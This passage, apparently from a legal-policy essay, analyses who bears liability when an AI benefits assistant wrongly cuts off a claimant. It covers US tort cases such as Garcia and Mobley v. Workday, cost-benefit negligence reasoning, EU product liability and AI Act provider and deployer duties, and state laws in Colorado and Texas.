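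*Garcia* and *Rodgers* are easier to reconcile than their outcomes suggest, because Rodgers complained about what a formula recommended and Garcia about how an app worked. The county's claimant could describe her complaint in either way, but a sensible lawyer would plead it as a complaint about design. If she says that the assistant gave the caseworker a wrong income figure, the vendor will call the figure information. Her design complaint would be that the assistant could not distinguish a one-off payment from a wage and that its screen hid the payslip from the caseworker.

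Google's part in *Garcia* matters more for the developer. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in building the component into a finished product and the combination was defective. Garcia alleged that engineers first built the underlying model at Google, and that Google later supplied the app's computing power, adapted to Character.AI's requirements. The judge found this enough for the claim to continue. She added that Google would not have supplied a component if the app's makers had only used similar technology that Google had made public. Google denied the allegations, and a spokesperson said it had not made "any component part" of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

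In the county's case, the first test depends on whether the model itself was defective, which is hard to show for a model that reads most documents correctly and that the vendor chose for this task. The second depends on how much the developer helped to build the assistant. A developer that sold the vendor an ordinary subscription would probably not be liable, but one whose engineers tuned the model for benefits files might be. The judge drew a similar line when she allowed a claim that Google had knowingly aided the company's wrongdoing, distinguishing substantial assistance from ordinary services sold to everyone.

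*Garcia* was a ruling on allegations, and no higher court reviewed it. The judge refused to let the defendants appeal early, according to McWaters and Stubblefield's *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (2026), and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the decision as part of a trend of courts extending their reasoning about the design of social media platforms to chatbots. But a California jury's March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube over addictive features was for negligence, and according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, courts are still deciding whether such features are products.

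AI companies still dispute that product liability applies to chatbots. In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT had worsened users' delusions or encouraged suicide (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In April a federal judge refused to end another suit against OpenAI, but the argument concerned a parallel state case (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Google argued in May that product liability is unsuitable for a chatbot's changing outputs (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). OpenAI has told a Florida court that ChatGPT cannot be a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

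### When the only loss is money

Even if every court accepted that software is a product, the county's claimant would probably lose. American product liability covers injury to people and damage to their property, but not purely financial loss, and most states apply a similar limit to negligence. Courts worry that one careless act can cost an unlimited number of people money. English negligence law has much the same limit, unless the defendant took on responsibility towards the person who lost the money.

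The claimant lost several weeks of payments. If she could not buy insulin and ended up in hospital, she could claim for bodily injury, but she would have to trace it back through the missed payments and the caseworker's approval. A disabled person whose software-assigned care hours were halved, as happened in Arkansas, might have a more direct claim for bedsores or a fall. Tort law therefore protects people fairly well from AI in hospitals, prisons or vehicles, but quite badly from AI in benefits offices, where much of the harm is lost payments.

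### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, defines software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and its preamble names AI systems. The revised directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. The revised directive does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

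Under the directive, the county's vendor would be the manufacturer. The developer could be liable as the maker of a component, because a component can be intangible. But it has a defence if the defect came from the design of the vendor's product or from the vendor's instructions, so the two companies would argue about whether the model misread the payslip or the vendor failed to tell it what to do with back wages. A company that substantially modifies a product and then markets it also becomes a manufacturer. Retraining a model for a job its developer had not planned for, with new risks, could well count as substantial modification. A public office that retrained a model itself might not become a manufacturer, because the rule seems to presuppose commercial activity.

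Software makers also remain liable for defects that appear after the sale if they still control updates. This rule suits models that developers revise every few months.

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company then has to disprove it. Such rules could have helped the Houston teachers' expert, who had to work at SAS's office with a pad and pen.

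But the directive would not help Europeans in the position of the Houston teachers or the county's claimant. It covers death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data. Its preamble excludes purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination, which are the usual harms of administrative software.

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that could have filled part of this gap. It dealt with claims that someone was at fault and covered any kind of loss that national law compensates. A claimant who proved that a company had broken a duty of care could have asked the court to presume that the breach influenced the AI's output. The Commission noted that the rules might also apply to claims against the state. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect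 of agreement among governments and the European Parliament.

The loss to people in the claimant's position is smaller than it sounds, because the proposal's preamble excluded harm that followed a human assessment where the AI had only given advice. The caseworker's quick approval would therefore have kept the county's claimant outside the rules. The drafters thought a claimant could trace such harm to a person without special help, but they do not seem to have considered how little an approval like the caseworker's can involve.

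### What care would have cost

In a negligence claim, the parties dispute which precautions a careful company would have taken. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand considered whether a barge owner was careless to leave his vessel unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. He reasoned that someone must take a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

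Suppose the county's assistant wrongly cuts off one claimant in 10,000, and each mistake costs $20,000 on average, counting illness and eviction. The expected loss is $20,000 ÷ 10,000, or $2 a case. A thorough human review of every file costs $3 a case, so under Hand's test nobody is negligent for leaving it out, even if reviewers would catch every mistake.

If a permanent software fix costs $500,000 and prevents an average of $2 of harm per case, it is worth its price once it covers 250,000 cases, or five counties of 50,000 cases each. A vendor serving twenty such counties would pay $0.50 a case and is negligent if it leaves the flaw unrepaired, while a vendor serving only one would pay $10 a case and can reasonably leave it. This also favours putting the duty on the developer of a general-purpose model, which can spread the cost over the most cases, as long as the repair works for all of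 them. The developer's scale is irrelevant if the fix is an instruction about one state's income rules.

The result depends heavily on how one describes the precaution. If all the mistakes occur in the 2% of files that contain irregular wages, the error rate in those files is one in 200 and the expected loss is $100 a file. Reviewing only those files still costs $3 each, or six cents a case across the whole caseload, so the county would be careless not to do it.

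Testing has to target the files where mistakes occur. If officials test 300 files at random, they have about a 3% chance of finding at least one mistake. If they test 300 files with irregular wages, the chance is about 78%. Suppliers and agencies that never look for mistakes cannot weigh the cost of a precaution against the probability and severity of harm, as Learned Hand's negligence formula requires, and a court could reasonably treat a cheap, targeted test as the precaution they should have taken.

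Hand's test measures loss in dollars, so it gives little weight to a small sum that a poor household badly needs. It also treats the cost of a precaution and the loss from omitting it as if they fell on the same people. Here the vendor would pay for the fix and claimants would suffer without it, so it matters how much of the loss the vendor expects to pay.

### Sharing a loss when one party is immune

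Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a jury puts 20% of the fault on the developer, 30% on the vendor and 50% on a state agency that is immune from damages. If each party pays only for its own share, the victim collects $20,000 from the developer and $30,000 from the vendor, and bears the other $50,000 herself. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole $100,000 from either company, and the companies then divide the loss between themselves. If they split the agency's share two to three, in proportion to their own fault, the developer pays $40,000 in total and the vendor $60,000.

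| Rule | Developer pays | Vendor pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Each pays its own share, vendor bankrupt | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Joint and several | $40,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several, vendor bankrupt | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

In the last row, a developer with a fifth of the fault pays for everything, which is what companies, and Justice Alito in the Bagram case, dislike about joint and several liability. Many American states have responded by restricting the rule, often to defendants with at least half the fault. Neither company would reach that threshold here, so the victim would again recover $50,000. States also differ on whether a jury may assign fault to an immune agency at all. If it may not, the companies' shares are 40% and 60% from the start.

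The rule also affects whether anyone prevents the harm. The developer in the earlier example could spend $0.50 a case to remove an expected loss of $2. If it expects to pay 20% of each loss, leaving the flaw costs it $0.40 a case, so it saves money by being negligent. If it expects to pay 40%, leaving the flaw costs it $0.80, so the repair is cheaper. These figures assume that every victim sues and wins. If only half do, a 40% share costs the developer $0.40 a case, and it again saves money by leaving the flaw.

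On balance, joint and several liability seems the better rule when the immune party is a public body. It is hard on the companies, but unlike the victim, they chose their customer, can price the risk and can insist on safeguards before they sell. They can also reallocate the cost through contractual indemnities. The new EU directive likewise makes all the companies responsible for a defective product jointly and severally liable, and someone else's contribution to the harm does not reduce what they owe the victim.

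### The vendor as the employer's agent

Discrimination law avoids the problem of purely financial loss because it lets people recover the wages they would have earned. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are using it to sue a software company rather than the employers that rejected them. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

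Federal employment laws define an employer to include "any agent" of that employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor can be such an agent if an employer delegates to it a function that employers have traditionally performed, such as rejecting applicants. She asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly designed its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who did not know about the design could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so nobody would be liable for it unless the vendor was an agent. She explained that a spreadsheet company does not become an agent when an employer uses its program to filter out applicants over forty, nor does an email provider when an employer uses its service to send rejections.

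Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose but let the disparate impact claim proceed. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a protected group without good reason, whether or not anyone intended it.

Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends the ruling on common-law grounds. An agent normally works under its principal's control, and an employer cannot see inside Workday's software, so Workday could argue that it is an independent contractor. Chang replies that the right to control is enough even if nobody exercises it, and that employers keep that right because they can switch features off, override results or end the contract. When a tool only makes recommendations, he would treat its vendor as an agent if recruiters almost always follow them, but not if they treat them as one consideration among several. He would exclude companies that publish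 a model for anyone to download, because no employer has delegated anything to them.

In October 2025 California adopted a similar definition in its employment regulations, covering anyone who performs a traditional employer function on an employer's behalf, including through automated systems. In June 2026 Lin let claims under California law proceed. She held that Workday can be directly liable as an agent without proof that a customer broke the law, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

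Nobody has yet proved discrimination. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people over forty to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up the group and to refuse wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence its software scored most of these people, that customers configure the tools and make the decisions, and that applicants report the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If that comparison holds up, it seriously weakens the plaintiffs' case, because it suggests that something other than the software was responsible. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

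Much of this would also apply to public employers. Lin relied on two decisions involving public employers, a Supreme Court decision about the Los Angeles water department's pension plan and an appeals court decision about jobs with the city of Montgomery, Alabama. The main employment discrimination statute covers state and local governments as well as companies, so a county that screened applicants with such a tool could be liable along with its vendor. Unlike its vendor, a state agency is immune from damages for age discrimination, although the vendor could argue that the age statute's agent clause covers only agents of private employers.

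The theory applies much less well to benefits, because it depends on the words "any agent" and the federal law against race discrimination in publicly funded programmes has no such clause. Private plaintiffs can sue under that law only for intentional discrimination, and Chang notes that the Justice Department repealed its own rules against disparate impact in December 2025. Housing is more promising, because the Fair Housing Act covers more than landlords. In 2023 a federal judge in Massachusetts let tenants with public housing vouchers sue the company whose screening score had counted against them, and the company later settled for more than $2 million.

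The county's claimant has no discrimination claim unless the assistant misreads some groups' payslips more often than others'. But *Mobley* is a better response to the vendor's favourite argument than most of the benefits cases. Judge Lin considered the job the customer had handed over and gave no weight to whether a person or a program did it. A legislature that wanted the same result for benefits could add three words about agents to the relevant statute.

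### Bills that would divide liability

One bill before Congress would expand AI developers' liability and another would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems to be products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, so unlike the EU directive it might give the county's claimant a case. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would protect developers from lawsuits over mistakes made by professionals such as doctors and lawyers who use their systems, if the developers publish documentation of how the systems work and where they fail. A benefits caseworker probably does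 not count as a professional under the bill. Neither bill has become law.

The LEAD Act would put most of the responsibility on developers, which suits a chatbot that the public uses directly. It suits the county's case less well, because the vendor and the county made several of the decisions that led to the mistake without modifying or misusing the system. The RISE Act assumes that users can check the system's work, but experiments on automation bias suggest that even radiologists often don't.

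States have passed narrower laws. Since January 2026, a California defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). These laws remove a defence but do not decide how developers, vendors and deployers should share the cost.

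Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, opposes special liability rules for AI. He argues that an applicant rejected because of his race suffers the same harm from a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm, and that special rules discourage the use of AI and favour companies that can afford lawyers. He approves of a Utah law that stops companies from using AI as an excuse. His argument is persuasive where ordinary law already gives the victim a remedy, but less so where the law requires proof of what a company knew or intended. *Challenges for Foundation Model Liability and Regulatory Regimes* (2025) identifies that requirement as a major obstacle to suing the makers of general-purpose models in the United States. Lyons accepts that if AI reveals a class of decisions against which the law protects people badly, the law is at fault. Decisions that wrongly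 take away a benefit because of a supplier's carelessness seem to be such a class.

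## Duties that statutes assign to providers and deployers

A tort case begins after someone has been harmed, and the court then decides what each party should have done. A statute can set each party's duties in advance, according to its role. Under restaurant hygiene rules, for example, an inspector can close a filthy kitchen before anyone falls ill, without having to prove that a particular meal caused harm.

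The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does this for AI. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used for the purposes listed in Annex III. One entry covers systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. If the county were a European municipality, its assistant would fall under that entry.

The vendor might claim an exception for systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a company makes that judgement about its own system, although the national authority that enforces the Act can overrule it. The claim would probably fail here because the assistant recommends an outcome, and because the exception never covers profiling, which includes automated evaluation of a person's economic situation. The caseworker's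 approval would not help either. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission takes the view in draft guidelines from May 2026 that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. The guidelines are not strictly binding, but Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect them to influence regulators.

### What providers and deployers must do

The EU AI Act, in the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes. A public authority can be either. If a vendor sells an assistant under its own name and a municipality uses it, the vendor is the provider and the municipality is the deployer. But a municipality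 that commissioned an assistant and launched it under its own name would be the provider from the start, even if its staff wrote none of the code.

Article 16 lists the provider's duties. The vendor must manage the assistant's risks, train and test it on suitable data, document how it works, build in automatic logs and state how accurate it is. It must also design the assistant so that a person can oversee it, and help that person notice automation bias. Before selling the assistant, the vendor must carry out a conformity assessment (a formal check against these requirements), attach the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. Afterwards it must correct any faults.

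The CE mark may reassure a municipality more than it should. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, notes that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III uses that involve outside assessors, so the vendor of a benefits assistant assesses its own system.

The deployer's duties are lighter than the provider's. According to *Article 26* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the municipality must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system puts people's health, safety or rights at risk, the municipality must stop using it and inform the provider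 and the authority. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database.

A caseworker who has only a few minutes for each file and cannot see the payslip may not have the necessary support. The municipality could therefore be breaking the law even if the assistant has made no mistakes, and an inspector could find a violation before any claimant loses her income.

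Under Article 27, public bodies must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The municipality must describe how it will use the assistant, how often and for how long, who is likely to be affected, how they could be harmed, who will oversee the system, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the authority. It may rely on an earlier assessment or one by the provider, and since the 2026 amendments it can reuse parts of its data protection assessment.

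The municipality can complete all of this without testing the assistant on any old files. Article 27 requires it only to consider possible harms and record them, which would probably not have satisfied Ben Green, who wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works. Similarly, the amended Act now lets deployers use sensitive personal data to look for bias, under strict conditions, but states that they are not obliged to look for it. The English judges in *Bridges* expected more of South Wales Police.

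### The claimant's right to an explanation

Most of these duties are owed to regulators, but the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out one owed to the claimant. She can demand an explanation from the deployer if it used the output of an Annex III system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she considers that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

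The Article 86 right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that it will remain secondary to the equivalent right in data protection law. It may matter more than that in benefits decisions. The data protection right concerns automated decisions, so after the *SCHUFA* ruling a claimant may have to show that the caseworker drew strongly on the assistant. Article 86 requires only that the municipality based its decision on the output. If "main elements" includes the monthly income that the municipality used, the claimant would learn what she needs to find the mistake.

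The claimant cannot demand anything from the vendor or the developer. Under the amended Article 77, however, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can obtain the documents required by the Act through the authority that enforces it, which must request them from the provider or deployer if necessary. If such a body takes an interest in her case, she has a forum that can examine the provider's documents as well as the municipality's.

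### What the developer must pass on

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build on them. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. It must also give companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties.

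Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, compares this information to a "model card", a standard summary of a model's uses, test results and known failures. The Act's minimum list covers less than a good model card. It includes the tasks the model is meant for, the uses the developer permits, the formats it accepts and the origin of its training data, but not error rates, so the vendor could receive everything on the list and still not know how often the model misreads a payslip.

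Only companies that build systems receive the information. The municipality, as a deployer, has no right to it and relies on the vendor's instructions. Developers of free, open-source models are mostly exempt from sharing it, so a vendor that builds on one may receive only what the developer chooses to publish.

Teichmann defends the overall division with four principles (control, foreseeability, benefit and capability) similar to the grounds for responsibility that Cooper and colleagues and Thompson discuss. The developer can foresee general faults in its model and the deployer controls how people use it, so each answers for its own part. This is sensible, but the misread payslip came from the model and the vendor's instructions together, and in such cases the Act relies on the developer and vendor to share enough information with each other.

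### How a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 moves the provider's duties to someone else in three situations, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the current text.

The simplest way for a municipality to become the provider of a high-risk system already on the market is to put its own name on it, although the contract may allocate the duties differently. Giving an assistant of this kind a friendly name and showing it next to the town's crest could be enough.

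A deployer also becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. Such a modification is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose.

Finally, a deployer becomes a provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

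In each case the original company stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The amendments also made refusal punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A company does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

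If the municipality had no vendor, it might subscribe to a developer's general-purpose chat product, and an employee might write a page of instructions telling the product to read claimants' documents and recommend whether payments should continue. Schnurr discusses a company that builds a recruiting tool by prompting a general-purpose system to rank CVs. He concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, even though it has made no technical changes. By the same reasoning, the municipality would have all the provider duties in Article 16 because of that page. If the employee had written the same page inside the vendor's finished assistant, as the vendor's instructions allowed, the municipality would have remained a deployer.

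The developer could avoid having to help by adding a sentence to its terms of use that forbids high-risk uses. Article 25 also requires companies that supply components for high-risk systems, now expressly including AI models, to agree in writing with the provider on what information and access they will give it. That rule has no exception for developers that forbid high-risk uses. Schnurr asked which rule prevails when a developer has forbidden the use. The amendments changed both rules but did not settle the question.

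If the municipality buys the vendor's assistant and fine-tunes it on ten years of its own decided files, the assistant could become more accurate overall but less accurate for, say, seasonal workers, whom the municipality may have treated badly in the past. If the vendor's conformity assessment did not allow for retraining, this is probably a substantial modification, which makes the municipality the provider. If the assessment did allow for it and the municipality stayed within the limits, it remains a deployer. Schnurr points out that vendors therefore have a strategic choice. A vendor that defines its assessment narrowly leaves any customer that adjusts the product responsible for a new one, so a municipality should read the assessment before signing. Fine-tuning would almost certainly not also make the municipality the provider of a new general-purpose model, because the Commission's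 guidance sets the threshold for that at roughly a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Many smaller changes are hard to classify. Schnurr's examples include an employer that adjusts the weights in a scoring system through the vendor's settings menu, and a vendor that replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which will happen often.

In the last version, the municipality buys an assistant to summarise and translate letters, which is not a high-risk use. If a manager then tells caseworkers to ask it whether claimants are over the income limit, the municipality has changed its purpose and becomes a provider. But caseworkers might start asking without being told to. Schnurr finds the law unclear in a similar case, where personnel staff use a general office assistant to compare job candidates. If such informal use easily counted as a change of purpose,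 many ordinary employers would become providers. If it rarely counted, the assistant could influence decisions about people's income while nobody had a provider's duties for that use, which is worse for claimants. Schnurr also doubts that Article 25 suits AI agents, which can plan their own work and may enter a high-risk area without anyone deciding that they should.

Becoming a provider could overwhelm a small municipality, because it would take on a provider's duties while keeping those of a deployer. The amended Act lets smaller companies, including those with several hundred employees, use a simplified form for their technical documentation. A benefits office probably doesn't count as an enterprise for this purpose, so a town of 5,000 people might have to write the full version.

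### When the duties apply

The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. The reasons given in its preamble are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

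| Duties | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models (Article 53) | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Providers and deployers of Annex III systems (Articles 16, 25, 26 and 27) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
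| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86 of the EU AI Act, so claimants formally already have a right to an explanation. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a claimant seeking an explanation would probably have to rely on data protection law.

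The last row of the table matters most to public bodies. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, the exemption covers a whole type of system once the provider has lawfully sold a single unit. A vendor that sells its benefits assistant to one municipality in November 2027 can therefore sell the same design to others for more than two and a half years without meeting the new requirements. It would also have a reason to avoid major improvements, which would end the exemption. Adding an instruction about back wages would presumably not count as a significant change, but switching to a better model might.

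Enforcement is uneven too. Vendors face the fines described above, but each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined. The Act does not list the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights among those that carry these fines, so national law has to set the penalty for breaching it. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It also supervises systems whose provider belongs to the same company group as the model's developer, while national authorities generally supervise other vendors and the public bodies that use their systems.

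The Act does not compensate anyone, which it leaves to the product liability directive and national law.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty of the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU), defines public responsibility by function. Governments that join must apply it to the use of AI by public authorities "or private actors acting on their behalf". A vendor that processes claims for a municipality could well be such an actor. To reach a similar result, an American claimant would have to show that the vendor's conduct counted as state action.

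For all other private companies, which would usually include the developer, each government can either apply the convention's obligations directly or take other suitable measures. Negotiators left that choice open after disagreement over how far the convention should cover the private sector. The convention also excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, so it would be little help to the families in Minab.

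The convention's provisions on remedies are promising. Governments must ensure that people receive enough information to contest decisions that an AI system made or "substantially informed", provided that the system can significantly affect human rights. A claimant would still be covered if a caseworker had approved the decision. But the convention binds governments, so she could not use it to sue the vendor.

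The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. Signing does not make its obligations binding. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Too few had done so by the start of 2026. Inside the EU it would change little, because the EU intends to implement it mainly through the AI Act.

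### Colorado and Texas

Colorado passed the first broad American law of this kind in 2024. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems in important decisions, including those about jobs, housing and essential government services. Developers had to give deployers documentation about training data, limitations and known risks. Deployers had to assess the system's impact every year and tell people they were using it. After an unfavourable decision, they had to give reasons and offer a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal. Anyone who intentionally and substantially modified a system became a developer, much as under Article 25.

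The right to correct wrong data would have suited the county's claimant well, but the law may well have left out county offices because it defined a deployer as a person "doing business" in Colorado.

The law never took effect. The legislature delayed it from February to June 2026, and in April a federal court put enforcement on hold during a lawsuit. In May the legislature replaced it with a narrower law, due to start in January 2027. The replacement drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments, and with them the duty to look for problems in advance. It still requires documentation from developers, notice to the people affected, and an explanation and human review after an unfavourable decision, which together are close to due process.

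Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, relies less on the distinction between providers and deployers. It forbids developing or deploying AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, but unequal results alone do not prove intent. Government agencies may not use AI to give people social scores, and must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. The county's claimant never interacts with the assistant, so the agency would not have to tell her about it. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, and must first allow 60 days to fix a violation.

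A separate Texas law, passed in 2025, covers government systems that make decisions about access to public services or are a "controlling factor" in those decisions. It tells the state's technology department to write minimum standards that agencies and local governments must adopt, on matters such as recording a system's performance before use and requiring vendors by contract to manage risks. Systems that only do preparatory work are exempt. A Texas county would probably argue that its assistant only prepares files for a caseworker, and whether the exemption applied would again depend on how often caseworkers disagree with the assistant.

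### Whether fixed roles help

Critics object that real supply chains do not divide neatly into providers and deployers. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, describes them as "far more complex and dynamic" than the Act's roles. Schnurr's paper for the same centre gives the example of a hospital that uses AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a ward alarm system uses that estimate to set how closely it monitors the patient. The vendor of the risk estimator updates it, as its conformity assessment allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system was designed for the old estimates, so it may now miss patients who are deteriorating. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification, and nobody has to assess the combination.

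A benefits office could run into the same problem if the assistant passed its income figures to a separate fraud detector. Only the hospital or the office can see both systems, which is a good reason for it to have its own duty to monitor them. Schnurr suggests that regulators could also check periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a large one. Otherwise he mostly wants clearer guidance and a narrow reading of "substantial modification", so that companies are not afraid to improve their products. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series his paper belongs to, and they would benefit from a narrow reading, but his examples are still convincing.

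Capacity is a more serious problem for small public bodies. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by a practitioner who helps deployers prepare, reports that many deployers treat their own duties as the vendor's job. The article is about small companies, but a small town hall is unlikely to do better. The Omnibus requires the Commission to consider local public authorities when it writes guidelines on Articles 25 and 26. Guidelines will not give a town someone who can test software, so several towns would probably need to share a tester.

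Poor information from further up the supply chain is the hardest problem to solve with paperwork. Brown's briefing for the Ada Lovelace Institute compares documentation for AI with the checks that electronics companies make on their raw materials. In 2021 Brazilian police found that companies had been buying gold mined illegally on Indigenous land, and some of it may have ended up in tablets, phones and games consoles. The manufacturers had codes of conduct for suppliers, and several used audits. Companies can therefore pass documents along correctly even when the first document is wrong.

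Brown proposes allocating duties according to transparency, incentives, efficacy and accountability, while recognising that the small company dealing with the customer often cannot fix a fault. He wants regulators to require information to flow in both directions, so that a deployer's complaint reaches whoever can repair the system. The AI Act only partly ensures this, because it requires the municipality to report serious incidents to the vendor but does not clearly require the vendor to tell the developer. If twenty municipalities found the same misreading, the developer might hear about it only from customers who chose to complain.

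Even so, what happened in Michigan without fixed roles is a strong argument for them. The people the state falsely accused of fraud spent years arguing about whether FAST and CSG had contributed enough to the harm, and never got a final answer. Under rules like the AI Act's, FAST would have known when it signed the contract that it had to test the system, explain its limits and design it for human oversight. The agency would have known that it had to staff that oversight. Either could have been in breach on the first day, whatever the other did, and a regulator could have acted in 2013 without the accused first having to find a lawyer.

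Assigning roles also prevents the parties from defending themselves against a claimant by blaming each other. A vendor accused of never testing the assistant cannot blame the caseworker, because the caseworker's duties are separate from its own. Roles work less well for a general-purpose model than for a purpose-built system, because whoever wrote the last set of instructions can become the provider, and may be the least able to carry out the provider's duties. A better rule for that case would leave the municipality responsible for testing its own use and require the developer to hand over its test results, whatever the developer's terms of use say.

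These roles also apply only if the software counts as AI. The AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people, which fairly describes Michigan's MiDAS. MiDAS, which ran on logic trees, did as much damage as any system in these cases, yet a European agency that bought the same software might have no duties under the Act.

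## Contracts and limits on use

Organisations in a supply chain agree by contract on who pays when something goes wrong, in addition to any duties a statute assigns. In the county case, the developer sells the vendor access to its model under one contract, and the vendor sells the county the finished assistant under another. The claimant signed neither, so neither can take away her right to notice and a hearing or stop her from suing the vendor. The contracts only determine which of the other parties ends up paying whatever she wins.

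The contracts rarely give the claimant any rights either. American law lets an outsider enforce a contract that the parties meant to benefit her, but courts generally presume that a government contract benefits the public only incidentally. The county could overcome that presumption by adding a sentence that lets claimants enforce the vendor's promises. Without that sentence, a claimant can still use the contract as evidence, as the Michigan plaintiffs did with FAST's promise of legal compliance.

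### What the usual terms would do for the county

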